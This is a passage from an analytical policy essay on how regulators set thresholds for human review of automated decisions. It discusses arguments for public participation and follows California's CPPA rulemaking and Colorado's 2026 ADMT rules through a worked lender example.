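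Participation can help a regulator find out what to investigate. The regulator can learn a lot without it by watching reviewers at work, reading their logs and planting errors in their files. It might even learn more that way than by asking reviewers, because few of them know what share of errors they catch. But researchers first have to know what to look for, and a survey only collects answers to the questions somebody thought of. According to Arnstein, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but the women had answered without knowing that free health insurance might be available. A refused applicant can tell the regulator that the file contained an ex-partner's debts, and a trial can then measure how often reviewers catch that kind of mistake.

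People who know the facts may also have reasons to distort them. A lender that says five minutes of review per file is unworkable may be protecting its margins, and reviewers worried about their jobs may exaggerate how many errors they catch. The regulator can check some of these claims against logs or what other lenders achieve. It will find it harder to learn whether managers discourage overrides, because that leaves little evidence and the reviewers who could describe it may be afraid to.

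The philosopher John Dewey remarked that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches. Fung points out that the wearer then needs only to complain. On that view, drafters should consult the people affected early and widely, but this argument does not require letting those people help write the rules.

Practitioners have sometimes contributed more than complaints. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) studied a project to automate the review of documents for lawsuits, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted from 2006 to 2011. Lawyers and computer scientists worked together through a long role-play of a case. The lawyers largely determined what the tests should measure and resisted simplifying the task to make it easier for the software. By 2012, litigants were using the technique in a real case. Drafters of a rule on human involvement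 would benefit from similar help in deciding what counts as a good review. However, the lawyers had leverage that benefit claimants rarely have, because the technology needed the legal profession's acceptance.

### The argument from legitimacy

A perfectly informed regulator would still have to choose whose interests to favour. The argument from legitimacy starts there:

1. A threshold for human involvement trades errors against delay and cost.
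2. Evidence alone can't determine the right trade.
3. The people who bear the errors, delay and cost should have a say in it.
4. Without participation, they don't have enough of one.
5. So the rule-maker should let them take part.

Suppose a benefits office's software proposes 2,000 refusals a month, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 667 hours, but the office's two reviewers can spare only 300 hours between them, enough for 900 reviews. If the rule requires a review before any refusal takes effect, the queue grows by 1,100 claims a month. If it requires review only for the 900 least certain refusals, no queue builds up, but nobody checks the other 1,100 for errors. The office could hire three more reviewers, but it would then have less money for other things. A trial could not settle how many weeks of waiting are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal.

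One objection to giving a say to those who bear a rule's burdens is that nearly everyone bears some. Taxpayers fund the reviewers, and claimants with strong cases wait behind those with weak ones. A principle that includes everyone gives no group a special claim. The best reply is that some people have much more at stake than others. A wrongful refusal may leave someone without rent money, while an extra reviewer costs each taxpayer a tiny amount. That is a good reason to seek out claimants who would not otherwise respond, but it would not justify giving them a veto.

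A more serious objection is that elected legislators already make the rules legitimate. The regulator answers to them, and they can weigh spending on human review against spending on hospitals and schools, which people consulted on a single rule never have to do. If the views of unelected participants prevail over a legislature's, the rule might be less democratic.

Fung replies that participation complements representation. Officials learn little from elections about issues that arise between them or cut across party lines, and the right influence threshold for automated lending is surely both. Legislators also leave many details undecided. If a statute requires "meaningful" involvement without defining it, someone else must decide how many minutes that means. Participation at that point doesn't reduce the legislature's authority, since legislators can still overrule the result. The reply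 is much weaker if legislators have debated a particular threshold and voted for it. An agency that then used a consultation to loosen that threshold would have a weaker claim to legitimacy than the legislature.

Another difficulty is that people who choose to take part can't speak for those who don't. Organisers of citizens' juries try to solve this by choosing members at random.

The argument leaves open how much power participants should have. Fung thinks advice is enough if officials have simply misread the public. But if a group has been shut out of decisions that serve others, he expects officials to ignore its advice too, so he thinks it needs real authority. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 a new city government let open assemblies set priorities for investment. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, and sewer coverage from 45% to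 98%. The governing party had wanted to move money to poor areas anyway, so the assemblies may not account for all of the improvement. Still, claimants whom a benefits office has wrongly accused of fraud would have reason to want more than a chance to comment on its rules.

### The argument from compliance

Some supporters of participation hope that it will also make rules easier to enforce:

1. Inspectors can't watch most reviews, so a rule on human involvement depends heavily on willing compliance.
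2. People comply more willingly with rules they helped to write.
3. The people who help to write the rule are the ones who have to follow it.
4. So participation improves compliance.

Rules on human review depend on reviewers' willing compliance. A log can record that a reviewer spent five minutes on a file, but not whether or how the reviewer considered it.

The evidence that taking part makes people more willing to comply is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Fung lists a lack of the respect needed to "command compliance and cooperation" among the failings that participation might remedy, but does not test whether it does. People who took part may understand the rule better, and a lender that told the regulator five minutes a file was feasible will struggle to argue later that it isn't. These are reasons to expect some effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

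Even if compliance did rise, the reason might be that the participants had made the rule easier to follow. Lenders would readily comply with a rule that counted a 90-second glance as review, for example. A regulator should therefore compare the draft with the final text before treating a high compliance rate as a success. It should also include affected people in the discussion when lenders propose changes, though this might slow agreement.

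The people who carry out a rule also usually don't help write it. A trade association's lawyer may help with the drafting, while a loan officer who has never heard of the consultation does the reviews. The association could explain the rule to its members, who may trust its account more than the regulator's. But that benefit comes from good communication, and the regulator could get much of it by publishing clear examples. The argument that participation improves compliance is therefore the weakest of the three, except where employers and the reviewers' own representatives negotiate the terms and both are bound by them.

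### Participation as cover

All three arguments hold only if participants can still change something. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which organisations use the appearance of participation to legitimise what they already planned to do. Their example is urban planning, where some cities require developers to hold workshops before they can get approval. Experts at these workshops may listen politely and then ignore what people need. Canada's questionnaire gives federal departments a similar, though small, incentive to consult for show, because it awards ten points for consultation.

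*The Right to AI* (2025) notes that people tend to experience late consultation as tokenistic, because they can no longer affect the fundamental decisions. Delgado, Barocas and Levy observe that some designers use participatory techniques to win acceptance for a system they have largely finished. Green argues that oversight can legitimise a faulty algorithm, and a consultation held after everything has been decided can legitimise a bad rule about reviewers in the same way.

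Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed for their 2023 survey thought weak participation was still better than none, including one who admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that weak participation can harm participants, strengthen whoever already has power, and crowd out something better. Whether it is better than none probably depends on the alternative. A regulator that would otherwise have consulted nobody might learn something from two hours with benefit claimants, as the Denver planners did from their residents. But if it later cites those two hours as a reason not to hold a proper consultation, the claimants would have been better off not taking part.

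The charge most weakens the arguments from knowledge and legitimacy. Facts that arrive after the text is final can't improve it, and having a say means little if nobody was going to act on it. The charge does less damage to the argument from compliance, because people might follow a rule more willingly if they mistakenly believed they had shaped it. A regulator that valued participation only for compliance would have little reason to correct them.

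Regulators can make it harder to use participation as cover by announcing at the start which parts of a rule are open and who fixed the others, and by publishing each draft with reasons for the changes they refused. They also need a plan for the answer they are least likely to want, which is that no system should make or shape a particular kind of decision, however good the reviewer. Some people will give that answer, and letting them participate includes "heeding their refusal", in the words of Data & Society (2023), a research organisation. An agency without the power to rule out such systems can at least say so before it asks, and report the answer to the legislature, which may have that power.

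## Public comment on a finished draft: California

In a public comment procedure, the rule-making body writes a complete draft, publishes it with reasons and invites anyone to respond by a deadline. It then decides alone what to change, so this counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. California used the procedure in 2024 and 2025 for privacy rules on automated decisions. Between the first and last drafts, the agency in charge reversed its position on decisions in which a human takes part.

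Californian voters created that agency, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), in November 2020 by approving a ballot measure that amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act. The law directs it to write regulations on 22 topics, including people's right to learn about, and opt out of, a business's use of "automated decisionmaking technology". The law doesn't define the term, so the agency had to set the influence threshold itself.

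### The procedure step by step

1. **Notice.** The agency announced its proposal on 22 November 2024. Under the CPPA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), any interested person could comment by email or post, and the agency would publish what they sent.
2. **Draft with reasons.** With the notice came a 142-page text and a 123-page statement explaining the purpose of each section and why the agency thought it necessary.
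3. **Comment period.** The original deadline was 14 January 2025. The agency extended it to 19 February because of the Los Angeles wildfires, which gave people 89 days in all.
4. **Hearings.** On 14 January and 19 February anyone could speak, including by video or telephone.
5. **Revised text.** The agency's board discussed amendments on 1 May, according to Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi (2025), in *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*. The agency published them on 9 May, with additions and deletions marked in colour.
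6. **Second comment period.** People had until 2 June, or 24 days. The CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) asked them to comment only on the changes, and promised a reply to comments on those changes or on eight documents the agency had added to its file.
7. **Written answers.** Staff grouped similar comments, summarised them and wrote a response to each group. The answers to the second round fill 141 pages.
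8. **Adoption.** The board approved the regulations unanimously on 24 July 2025 and sent them to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks regulations before they take effect.

The package also covered cybersecurity audits, insurance companies and requests to delete or correct data. To comment on human reviewers, a rejected loan applicant had to find the right definition on pages 2 and 3 of the draft and work out that their rights depended on it.

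### One definition through the drafts

The definition of the technology covered was revised before the formal procedure began, so people who waited for the formal notice were responding to a changed text. A draft for the board's December 2023 meeting, quoted in Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that made a decision or helped to "facilitate" a human one. By July 2024, the CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) had the narrower "substantially facilitate".

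| Draft | Technology the rules would cover | What would keep it outside |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Makes or executes a decision, or facilitates a human's decision | Having no part in the decision |
| July and November 2024 | Executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it | A human decides, and the output is not a key factor |
| May and July 2025 | Replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it | A human with the right knowledge and authority analyses the output and other relevant information |

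The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) defined "substantially facilitate" as using the software's output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. It gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. Two more examples dealt with spreadsheets, which people had raised during the agency's earlier, informal consultation. The draft covered a spreadsheet if a business used it to run a regression on its best managers' data and promoted the junior staff who resembled them, but not if a manager used it to add up scores given by colleagues. The examples were useful because they based coverage on how the software affected the decision rather than on how sophisticated it was. The agency later deleted them as unnecessary.

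The CPPA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) defended the broad threshold on the grounds that people can be harmed when human decision-makers rely heavily on a machine. The agency therefore found it "necessary" for the rules to cover "significant reliance on this technology by humans". Less than six months later, it removed such reliance from the rules and called that change necessary too. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explained that it wanted to focus "at this time" on a higher-risk use, "a use without any human involvement", and to make the rules simpler for businesses.

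"Substantially replace" sounds like a slightly higher point on the same scale, but the adopted definition measures something else. As Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes it, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

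- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under the November draft, whether the rules covered a decision depended on how much the score counted, but under the final draft it depends on what the reviewer knew, did and was allowed to do. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the decision, even if the reviewer follows the score every time and the score may have determined every outcome.

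Under the test, someone who clicks "approve" without understanding the score or reading anything else doesn't count as a human reviewer. This is stricter than a literal reading of "solely automated" and resembles the European guidelines of 2017. But the agency's claim to be in line with Europe is only partly right, because the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly a lender draws on a score, which is closer to the threshold that California gave up.

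### The lender under the two definitions

The November draft would almost certainly have covered the lender introduced earlier, whose loan officer spends 90 seconds on each file and sees a score on it. That practice is nearly identical to the draft's example.

Under the adopted test, the lender needs to show that its officer meets each condition. The knowledge condition is the easiest to meet, since the lender can train the officer to interpret a score of 62. The officer departs from the software on 300 applications a year, which is good evidence of authority. The lender is most at risk of failing the analysis condition, because in 90 seconds the officer could perhaps compare the score with the applicant's income and existing debts, but could hardly check a payslip or ask about a debt that looks wrong. If the officer reads only the score, the lender fails the test no matter how many scores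 the officer overrides.

If the lender concludes that 90 seconds is too short and doubles it, the change would add 250 hours a year, or $10,000 at $40 an hour. The lender could instead accept that the rules cover it. It would then have to tell applicants in advance that it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system processed their data and how the lender used the result. It would also have to carry out a risk assessment, which documents how the processing could affect people's privacy.

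The lender does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human. The person hearing the appeal must meet much the same three conditions and also consider whatever the applicant sends in support. If the lender refuses 3,000 people a year, a tenth of them appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, appeals will take 100 hours a year, compared with the 250 hours it already takes to review every file.

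The agency estimated that 5,233 firms would have to follow the rules on automated decisions, at a total cost of about $448 million over ten years. That averages roughly $8,600 a firm each year, excluding the cost of the risk assessment. The average is a poor guide to any one lender's costs, but on these figures some lenders might do better to drop the officer and offer appeals than to make the officer's review good enough to count under the rules.

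That wouldn't necessarily hurt applicants. Mediocre review of every file can add more errors than it removes, and an appeal brings in information the officer never had. Applicants may be worse off if the lender keeps the officer and passes the test, because then the rules on automated decisions give them no notice, explanation or appeal. They have to trust that the officer's analysis is as good as the definition assumes.

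### Objections from both sides

Business groups had asked for something close to the new threshold in the first round. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the law allowed an opt-out only for significant decisions "made without human involvement". Another commenter reached the same conclusion from the statute's wording, arguing in a first-round letter to the CPPA that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term of art for decisions based solely on automated processing, so a definition that included help for human decision-makers went beyond the law.

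After the agency narrowed the definition, some businesses welcomed it and others wanted further changes. The California Association of Realtors wrote on 30 May to reaffirm the concerns in its February letter, which is in the CPPA's second-round file. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises and answers the second round, describes comments that the human involvement test was too vague. These commenters wanted the test to refer to "necessary" rather than "relevant" information. They argued that businesses would judge relevance differently and that a reviewer might be unable to go through everything relevant. They also suggested that a business should meet the test if it has a protocol for the information a decision needs.

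They had a point about vagueness, since almost anything about a person's finances could be relevant to a loan and the definition sets no limit. But "necessary" would have let a lender list the required information in advance and ignore anything unusual about a case. One of the better reasons to have an officer is to catch mistakes such as an ex-partner's debts appearing on the applicant's file. If the protocol requires the score and a declared income, an officer could follow it perfectly and never notice that the debts belong to someone else.

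The agency refused the change, saying that "necessary" would not protect privacy any better and that the reviewer clearly didn't have to analyse "all" information. This should reassure a business that feared having to search through everything, but it doesn't help anyone decide which information is relevant.

The same commenters wanted the test to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", not that they review each result. This would have been a much larger concession, because a lender could have checked only a few files, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to permit, and still claimed human involvement in every decision. The agency kept its wording, so each decision needs its own review.

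Critics on the other side thought the agency had conceded far too much. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the new definition ignored research showing that people rely too much on automated systems. Other commenters warned that companies could escape the rules with only a human's "glancing involvement" and could in effect certify themselves out of regulation.

Some commenters accepted that the agency might keep the narrow definition and proposed stronger wording for it. Under their wording, reviewers would need "sufficient authority, resources, and time" and would have to consider a thorough description from the developer of how the system reaches its decisions. The commenters also wanted reasonable guidelines on how many decisions one person should handle.

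The agency refused this too. It replied that the regulations already require a reviewer to analyse the output, "which includes devoting the necessary time and resources to complete that requirement". That reading is sensible, but it makes the refusal harder to understand. If the definition already requires enough time, adding the word "time" would have placed no new burden on compliant businesses, and managers, who may never read a statement of reasons, would have seen that their targets matter. Perhaps the agency wanted to avoid arguments about how many minutes are enough, but the parties will have those arguments anyway, over the meaning of "analyse".

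The agency's answer on bias missed much of the complaint. The commenters had raised automation bias, and the agency replied that existing law forbids unlawful discrimination. An officer who unquestioningly accepts a score based on a mistyped income shows automation bias without discriminating against anyone. The proposed wording wouldn't have fixed this either. Participants in the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues had four minutes and were free to choose, but still followed skewed recommendations. Testing reviewers with planted errors would have addressed the problem more directly than adding another adjective to the definition.

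The agency answered the charge of self-certification by saying that a business using covered technology without following the rules would be breaking the law. That is true, but the critics were worried about whether anyone would detect violations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates Cyber Risk ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025) had cited New York City, where employers must publish notices and bias audits if software substantially assists or replaces their hiring decisions. Researchers checked 391 employers and found notices for 3% and audits for 5%. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough role to be covered.

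CDT made this criticism of the first draft, so the broader definition would not have solved the problem, but it would probably have been easier to enforce. An inspector can compare a year of scores with a year of decisions and see whether the decisions follow the scores. Under the adopted test, the inspector has to find out what an officer was doing during those 90 seconds, and none of the three conditions requires the lender to keep a record of that.

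The agency made one change to the definition in the second round. Businesses feared that the words "includes profiling" would cover profiling that decided nothing, and the agency added that profiling counts only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It called this a clarification. The agency's official answers are not part of the regulation, but both sides may be able to quote them in a later dispute, businesses for the assurance about "all" information and their critics for the assurance about time.

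### Other safeguards that went with the definition

The November draft's section on risk assessments also listed safeguards that a business "may consider", including evaluating the need for human involvement and setting up policies and training to match. The agency deleted this suggestion because the new definition excluded uses in which a human took part. That reasoning is odd, because the uses still covered are the ones without adequate human involvement, where a business most needs to ask whether it should add some.

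The board removed a requirement from the same section. Businesses would have had to state whether they had evaluated the technology to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate, and what policies and training they had to keep it that way. In the final version, such policies are only an example of a safeguard to consider. This may have been the greater loss for people subject to the decisions, since a check on the system's errors is useful whether or not there is a reviewer. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation* reports that the board also dropped a requirement to detail how companies ensure the quality of the data their systems process.

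The draft would have required businesses to notify people after an adverse decision. The agency removed this requirement to reduce the number of notices, reasoning that people would already have received one before the business used the technology. But an applicant who saw a notice when applying may not remember it when a refusal arrives weeks later, which is when an appeal becomes useful.

When the agency relaxed the rules on reviewers, it also narrowed the trigger. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, but kept lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A section that would have banned processing when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits became a statement of what a risk assessment is for. Under the first draft, a business might have had to conclude that it should not use a system at all, and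 this change removed that possibility.

### What moved the text

According to its final statement, the agency changed the definition in response to commenters who recommended narrowing it to match other jurisdictions. This is believable because the adopted phrase is close to CalChamber's. However, the agency received comments on both sides, so the comments alone can't explain why it sided with one group.

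The agency gave more weight to the burden on businesses than it had before. It doesn't seem to have been persuaded that the broad definition was illegal. In its answers it maintained that both versions were within its powers, and that the statute did not limit it to "solely" automated decisions. It also reported no new evidence that people rely on scores less than it had thought. The eight documents it added to the file in May included Colorado's privacy rules, California's own employment regulations and a European court judgment, but no study of how well people review a system's output. A regulator is entitled to give more weight to the burden on businesses, but it should then say that it has accepted more risk to applicants. In its final statement, the agency mostly cites "clarity" and simpler implementation.

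Politics probably played a part. CalChamber accused the agency of trying to "legislate through rulemaking", and a second-round commenter complained that the rules covered areas where legislators and the governor were still working. Governor Gavin Newsom had written to the agency in April 2025, shortly before the revised draft, urging it to stay within its mandate. In its replies, the agency described the regulations as aligned with the efforts of Newsom and the Legislature. If it expected to lose a fight with them, it had good reason to settle for a narrower rule and say it might revisit the definition, as it did. The comments and replies can't show how much this influenced the board.

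Cost estimates gave opponents a strong argument. Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* reports that the state's first impact assessment predicted $31 billion less investment and the loss of 98,000 jobs. After the revision, the agency cut its estimate of direct costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Part of that reduction came from shorter cybersecurity audits and part from a corrected assumption about what businesses were already doing, so the new definition doesn't account for all of it. The audits still make up 71% of the cost, compared with 9% for the rules on automated decisions. The agency produced the lower estimate after it had chosen its amendments, so only the original figures could have prompted them.

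These estimates are also hard to use for choosing a threshold because they leave out the benefits of the rules on automated decisions. The agency put a dollar value on the benefits of the audits and risk assessments, mainly from less cybercrime, but said it could not quantify what the automated-decision rules would bring, such as transparency and control over personal information. Covering another thousand lenders therefore raises the estimated costs, while correcting wrong refusals for their applicants adds nothing to the estimated benefits, so the narrowest definition always looks best. A trial of how many errors reviewers catch, and what those errors cost people, would have given the agency an estimate to weigh against the compliance costs.

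Most likely, the agency took the wording from business comments and was willing to use it because of cost and political pressure. Those who preferred the November draft were at a disadvantage because they had 89 days to comment on a definition they broadly liked, but only 24 days to respond after the agency dropped it.

### Since adoption

Lawyers quickly noticed that the definition could benefit their clients. The National Law Review describes a "human involvement" exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if their reviewers meet the conditions. The advice is accurate, and could do some good if companies respond by training reviewers and giving them more to read. It also confirms that firms will use human involvement to avoid the rules, as they can under Article 22 of the GDPR.

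The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler had expected in *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025). But the duties on automated decisions don't bind businesses until 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 there was no record of enforcement or compliance by which to judge the test.

The first figures are due later still. By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, and for which kinds of processing. A lender that considers its officer's 90-second review sufficient will not count its loan decisions as automated, so the figures will not cover them. The agency will have to investigate to learn whether the officer is really reviewing those decisions.

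## Consultation in stages: Colorado

A rule-making body that consults in stages asks for views at several points, starting before it has drafted a rule. In California's formal procedure, people mostly asked the agency to change wording it had already defended over 123 pages. People who answer an open question before drafting begins can influence which issues the draft covers. But early answers tend to be vaguer, because people can't check how a rule would treat their own loan application until the rule is written. Colorado consulted in stages in 2026, and at one stage it published two versions of its influence threshold and asked the public which to adopt.

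### The Act behind the rules

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI Act in May 2024. The Act was meant to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, but the state never implemented it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In autumn 2025 the governor set up a working group to propose a replacement. The legislature enacted the group's framework largely intact as SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

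The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's framework (2026) and the Act share some of their most important wording. In the framework, a system "materially influences" a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" (one that is not too small to matter) used in making it, and the Act uses the same phrase. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the group also proposed an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome and a chance to request human review. The Act includes both. The legislature left out much of the 2024 law, including mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

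The working group had more influence over the result than anyone who commented later, and people could join it only by invitation. An invited group can bargain over a text, which dozens of separate commenters can't do, but the bargain reflects only the interests of those invited. The framework is a draft law, so it doesn't show which members wanted which clause or what they gave up to get it.

The Act settled most of the choices involved in writing a rule on human involvement. People can request human review of a decision that has a material legal or similarly significant effect in a listed area, such as lending, employment, housing or insurance. A business must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.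 Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Until 2030, businesses generally get notice and 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

The attorney general's office, the Colorado Department of Law, had to write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. It could also clarify the term "materially influence".

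| Date | Stage | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Governor's working group | Nearly everything, for its members |
| 14 May 2026 | Governor signs the Act | The details left to the department |
| 15 June–13 July | Public questions, with no draft | What the rules should cover and how |
| 11 August | Draft rules and two versions of the threshold | The choice of version, and all the wording |
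| 6 October | Interim draft | The wording |
| 26 October | Hearing and last day for comments | The wording |
| 19 November | Adoption | Nothing, short of a new rule-making or a court order |

### Questions before a draft

The Colorado Department of Law took early comments through an online form, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). The department's list of questions, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), covered both this Act and a separate law on chatbots. The department asked how to tell whether a review had been "meaningful", what training reviewers need, and whether the volume of decisions or the size of a business should affect what counts as commercially reasonable. It also asked what risks requiring more human involvement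 might create, and whether any empirical research supported particular rules.

The question about risks was a good one, since reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Someone with trial results could have submitted them before the department settled on a text. But the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), published in August, cites no study of how many errors reviewers catch. An open question can bring in evidence only if somebody has it, and few lenders would volunteer figures on their wrongful refusals.

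Most of the questions quoted the Act and asked how to clarify it, which suited lawyers better than loan applicants. A refused applicant could easily say which form of notice would have helped, but would find it much harder to suggest "objective indicators" of material influence without legal training.

The early stage affected the agenda. The department didn't have to define "materially influence", but it said in its notice of rulemaking that many early commenters had urged it to. One of them, the tech industry's Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), wanted a higher threshold. It complained that Colorado's was much lower than California's "replace or substantially replace", and proposed presuming that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

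### Two versions of the threshold

In August the department published draft rules that did not define material influence. It put two possible definitions in the hearing notice, so anyone who read only the draft would have missed the most important choice. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) calls one of the definitions, Standard 1, the lower threshold.

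| | Standard 1: lower threshold | Standard 2: higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if | Its impact is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count, if they played a significantly larger role |
| A business can rebut the presumption by showing that | The decision-maker recorded an independent judgement first, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied another documented cut-off | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that fits the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis |

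Suppose a lender bases 30% of a loan decision on a software score and 70% on an interview and bank statements. Standard 1 covers the decision because a 30% factor is not trifling. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the decision isn't covered because the other evidence played a significantly larger role. This makes Standard 2 a strained reading of the Act, since few people would call 30% of a loan decision too small to matter.

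Both versions contain the same rebuttable presumption, which means that the department assumes material influence unless the business shows otherwise. The presumption applies if three things are true of an output such as a score, rank or recommendation:

- it concerns the individual whose case is being decided;
- the decision-maker reviews it before or during the decision, or the business uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees;
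- it is consistent with the outcome.

This should make Colorado's rule easier to enforce than California's. The department can compare the scores with the decisions, and the lender then has to produce evidence about the officer.

### The lender in Colorado

The lender from the earlier sections receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 3,000. Its officer sees a score on every file and agrees with it 97% of the time. If that rate also holds among the refusals, the presumption applies to 2,910 of them. In the other 90, the officer refused applicants the software would have approved, so the software's output doesn't match the outcome.

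Under Standard 1, the lender would struggle to rebut the presumption for most of the 2,910 refusals, because the officer saw the score, followed it and recorded no view beforehand. The lender could exclude some refusals by pointing to another rule it applies consistently, such as a fixed limit on debts relative to income. If 800 of these applicants were over that limit, about 2,110 refusals would remain.

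The lender could do better by hiding the score until the officer had recorded a provisional decision. If this added 30 seconds to each file, it would take about 83 hours a year. Hiding the score would be the simplest way to escape the rules under Standard 1, and it would also make the officer's agreement with the software more informative.

The lender has more arguments under Standard 2. Much as in California, it could cite the officer's training, the 300 departures from the score each year, and other information in the file that supports the refusal. The weak point is again the 90 seconds, which leave little time for an independent review of "substantial" information. But the lender could make this argument after the event without changing how the officer works, whereas it could show a judgement made before the officer saw the score only if the officer had recorded one at the time.

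The department chose Standard 2 for the interim draft of 6 October but added factors that would count against this lender. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the analysis also includes whether internal materials tell staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the system processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate. A staff manual with the instruction "follow the score unless there is a clear error" would count against the lender, as would a model that uses hundreds of variables the officer never sees. In one of the draft's examples, a tool scores candidates for promotion, and the presumption applies even though the manager interviews everyone and reads their files.

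National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) describes the chosen standard as closer to California's, but with an important difference in the presumption. In California, a decision falls outside the rules if the officer meets the conditions, whereas in Colorado the lender can offer similar facts as evidence but may still lose.

### Is agreement evidence of influence?

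The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed Standard 2 but criticized the presumption. Writing for the chamber on the day of the hearing, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it is triggered even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as accurate software. Crenshaw said the rule therefore "penalizes accuracy" and gives businesses less reason to pay for human review.

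The logic is right, because agreement alone can't show whether the officer followed the score. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the lender has the officer, the logs and the training manual. An applicant or an inspector has almost none of that. If the officer does reach an independent view, the lender can avoid the problem by having the officer write it down before seeing the score.

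The chamber wanted to remove the consistency requirement and make factors such as authority and independent review the standard. Deleting the words alone would do the opposite of what it wanted, because the presumption would then also cover the officer's 300 departures. If the factors replaced the presumption, the lender would no longer have to prove anything at the outset. The department would have to show that an officer with the right training and authority hadn't really used them, which is roughly the task California gave its own agency.

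The adopted rules don't appear to have gone that far. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if the employer uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or if it produces the decision without meaningful human involvement. The firm advises employers not to assume that a manager's final decision takes the process outside the Act.

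### Human review after a refusal

Besides setting the threshold for who can ask for a review, the rules determine what those people get. The Colorado Department of Law's August text, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), went well beyond the Act on this second point. The department revised the text after reading more than 60 comments.

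| Issue | August draft | October interim draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Where feasible, someone who did not make the decision and does not work under the person who did | Someone inside or outside the business, with conditions for outsiders |
| Pressure on the reviewer | No steering by upper management, and protection from retaliation | Protection from steering and retaliation |
| Software | Covered technology may not assist | Covered technology may not perform the review, but tools that only summarise, organise or draft may assist |
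| Deadlines | Confirm the request in 10 days and finish in 45 | The same |
| Commercial reasonableness | Seven factors, none decisive | The same factors, with food, shelter and required medical care as examples of basic needs |
| Reasons for the refusal | The business must give the principal reasons | No separate requirement, though several examples still refer to them |

The protection from steering addresses a problem that made human involvement ineffective in the Polish job centres, where managers discouraged overrides. The August draft also required records of the reviewer's identity and training, the time of the review, the evidence available and a written justification. An inspector could check most of these. Another provision treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review had been meaningful. That is poor evidence, because a reviewer who decided at random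 would also reverse many decisions.

Allowing outside reviewers probably helps small lenders, which may have nobody independent of the original decision. According to Mondaq, the lender must remain accountable, and its contract with the outside firm must prevent it from influencing individual decisions. The lender may supervise the firm's administration and performance, but not particular outcomes. Even so, a firm that reverses many refusals may worry that the lender won't renew its contract.

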